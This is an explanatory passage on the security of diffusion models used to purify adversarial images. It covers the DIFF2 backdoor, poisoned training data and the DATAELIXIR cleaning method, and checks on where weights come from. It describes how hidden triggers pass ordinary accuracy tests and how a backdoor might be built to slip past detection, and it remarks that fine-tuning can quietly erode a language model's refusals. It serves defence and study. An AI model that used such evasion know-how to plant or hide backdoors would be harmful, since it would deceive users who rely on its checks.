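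ImageNet-RIB doesn't include adversarial attacks, so it can't show how much adversarial robustness a network would lose. But in the experiments, fine-tuning reduces errors on the new examples, and nothing in its objective protects abilities that those examples don't require. Similarly, if a language model trained to refuse harmful requests is fine-tuned only on harmless examples, those examples give no direct signal about whether it still refuses, so its refusals need a separate test afterwards.

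### Backdoors in a diffusion model

Frozen weights avoid this erosion but also preserve anything harmful someone put into them. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), Li, Pang and colleagues built such a backdoor, called DIFF2, into diffusion models used for purification and smoothing. The attacker publishes the altered weights, and a user downloads them to protect a classifier the attacker has never seen.

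The table compares the original diffusion model with the backdoored one. "Attacked" images have ordinary adversarial perturbations, and "triggered" images contain the pattern that activates the backdoor.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images | Errors on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 89.2% | 86.3% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.7% |
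| CIFAR-100, original | 61.1% | 51.2% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100, backdoored | 60.1% | 51.7% | 94.1% |
| CelebA, original | 75.4% | 42.7% | 37.2% |
| CelebA, backdoored | 75.3% | 41.0% | 70.5% |

A user who tested the backdoored model on clean and attacked images would have no reason to reject it. The trigger pattern does little harm by itself on the two CIFAR datasets, since triggered images cause hardly more errors than clean ones with the original diffusion model.

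The attacks in this test were weak. The 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about twice what DiffPure achieves against attacks that use exact gradients. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor passes the kind of test a typical user might run. Li and colleagues didn't report results for a stronger attack, which might reveal a difference between the two models.

The backdoor worked less well when the protected classifier was very different from the one the attacker had used to prepare it. A vision transformer misclassified 35.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78% to 79% for three convolutional networks. Preparing the backdoor with three convolutional networks instead of one raised the transformer's error rate only to 38.2%. Including a vision transformer in the preparation narrowed the gap, raising the transformer's error rate to 57.3%.

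In randomized smoothing, the backdoor lowered certified accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images from 59.8% to 8.7% at an l2 radius of 0.5. On clean images, certified accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%. The smoothing theorem still holds with a backdoored denoiser, so no trigger smaller than a clean image's certified radius can change that image's predicted label. But the attacker can use a larger trigger, and smoothing may then certify a wrong label for the triggered image.

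One of the certified figures looks wrong. For triggered images, Li and colleagues report certified accuracy of 8.7% at radius 0.5 and 17.4% at radius 1.0, and suggest that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger. But any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so accuracy can't rise with the radius in a single test. The two figures may come from different settings, or one may be a mistake.

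### Poisoned training data

A diffusion model can also acquire a blind spot without anyone altering its training procedure. *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion models to clean training sets in which an attacker has added triggers to some images and changed their labels. It repeatedly adds noise to each image and denoises it. If the predicted label changes along the way, it flags the image as suspicious and looks for a clean version and the correct label.

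Cleaning the dataset with a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images almost completely removed BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a small pattern on images. The pattern triggered the attack in a classifier trained on the cleaned dataset only 0.73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test with a diffusion model trained on images that contained the BadNets pattern.

| Attack on the dataset | Attack success with the clean diffusion model | Attack success with the poisoned one |
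|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.73% | 99.76% |
| Blended | 1.11% | 1.54% |
| SSBA | 1.31% | 0.97% |
| IA | 0.58% | 0.71% |
| LIRA | 0.80% | 0.78% |

The poisoned diffusion model failed completely against the trigger pattern it had learned but worked normally against the other four. A diffusion model learns to restore whatever is common in its training images, so if the trigger is common there, nothing in its training teaches the model to remove it.

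Even with the poisoned diffusion model, the method changed the labels of 85.48% of the BadNets images, but the remaining poisoned images still gave the attacker almost complete control over the classifier.

Describing a model as "trained on clean data" therefore makes an assumption about its history that tests on unrelated attacks can't confirm. For users without trustworthy data, Zhou and colleagues suggest training the diffusion model on images from many unverified sources. Their results support this only if those sources don't contain the trigger that the user later needs to remove, which is hard to check when the trigger is unknown.

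The subject of the diffusion model's training images mattered much less than whether the model was contaminated. A model trained on celebrity faces still reduced BadNets' success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.36%, though the final classifier's clean accuracy was almost four points lower than with a CIFAR-10 model. But Du and colleagues found that a purifier trained on food pictures lost most of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their task was harder because their attacker optimized a new perturbation against each purifier, whereas BadNets uses a fixed pattern chosen in advance.

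### Checking where weights come from

Accuracy tests can detect a poor denoiser but not a hidden trigger, so a user also needs evidence of where the weights came from. The simplest precaution is to download them from the original developers and compare the file's cryptographic hash with the published one. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developers published. It doesn't verify the training data, so the user also needs a record of which images the developers used and how they collected them.

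Fine-tuning requires the same care. In another experiment, Li and colleagues contaminated only the CIFAR-10 images used to fine-tune a clean diffusion model.

| Contaminated share of fine-tuning images | Clean accuracy | Errors on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |
| 1% | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 88.9% | 79.1% |

Clean accuracy was nearly the same as with the original model in every row, so someone who adapts a trusted diffusion model with pictures from the web needs to check those pictures too.

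Li and colleagues also propose a direct test of the diffusion model:

1. Take about 100 clean images and add so much noise that almost nothing of them remains.
2. Run the full reverse process to generate new images.
3. Classify the results and measure how evenly they are spread over the classes.

A normal model should generate images of many classes, while a backdoored model's images may cluster in the class the attacker chose. In a trial with ten normal and ten backdoored models, the difference was clear when the backdoor was designed to produce one class, but the results overlapped when it was designed only to cause some error. The test also requires a diffusion model that normally generates varied classes, and an attacker who knew about the test might be able to design a backdoor that passes it.

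Other defences did worse. Forcing the purified image to stay within 8/255 of the input left the error rate on triggered images at 85.6% and reduced accuracy on ordinary attacked images to 33.4%. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the classifier after the purifier reduced the error rate on triggered images to 22.2%, but it rose to 49.5% when the attacker prepared for such a classifier. Li and colleagues argue that Elijah, an existing detector of backdoored diffusion models, wouldn't work against DIFF2 because Elijah looks for triggers in the random noise from which generation starts.

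Users can also compare two diffusion models from unrelated developers. If a classifier often labels the same images differently depending on which model purified them, those images are worth inspecting. This could plausibly reveal a poisoned model, because the contaminated model in the experiments on poisoned training data failed only on its own trigger. But the comparison is useful only if the test images include triggered ones, and ordinary differences between purifiers would cause false alarms.

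### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

DiffPure and denoised smoothing avoid the losses from fine-tuning because they leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged. The model therefore denoises photographs like those in its training set exactly as well as it did before becoming part of a defence.

Robustness, however, belongs to the combination of added noise, denoiser and classifier, and an attacker can optimize against all of them together. The denoiser assigns no labels, so it has no robust accuracy of its own to keep. Hua and colleagues could measure how much existing robustness survived reuse, but a diffusion purifier has no earlier figure to compare with. Changing the classifier or the noise level calls for a new test.

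Zhang and colleagues' universal perturbation is a closer parallel. Attackers can also use public diffusion weights, and perturbations developed on one diffusion purifier often work against others. Keeping the classifier secret therefore protects less than it may seem to.

Adapting the diffusion model's weights to a new task, as Choi and colleagues did with a text-to-image model, brings back the risk of losing some of what the model learned in pretraining. Hwang and colleagues' results can't predict how large the loss would be, because they tested classifiers and found the collapse only in those with CLIP pretraining. But researchers could easily apply the same procedure to a denoiser by fine-tuning it on one dataset and measuring its accuracy on several others before and after. Losses on other kinds of image may not matter for a denoiser meant to protect only one classifier, but they do matter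 if the user wants a single general denoiser for many tasks, which was the reason for choosing a text-to-image model.
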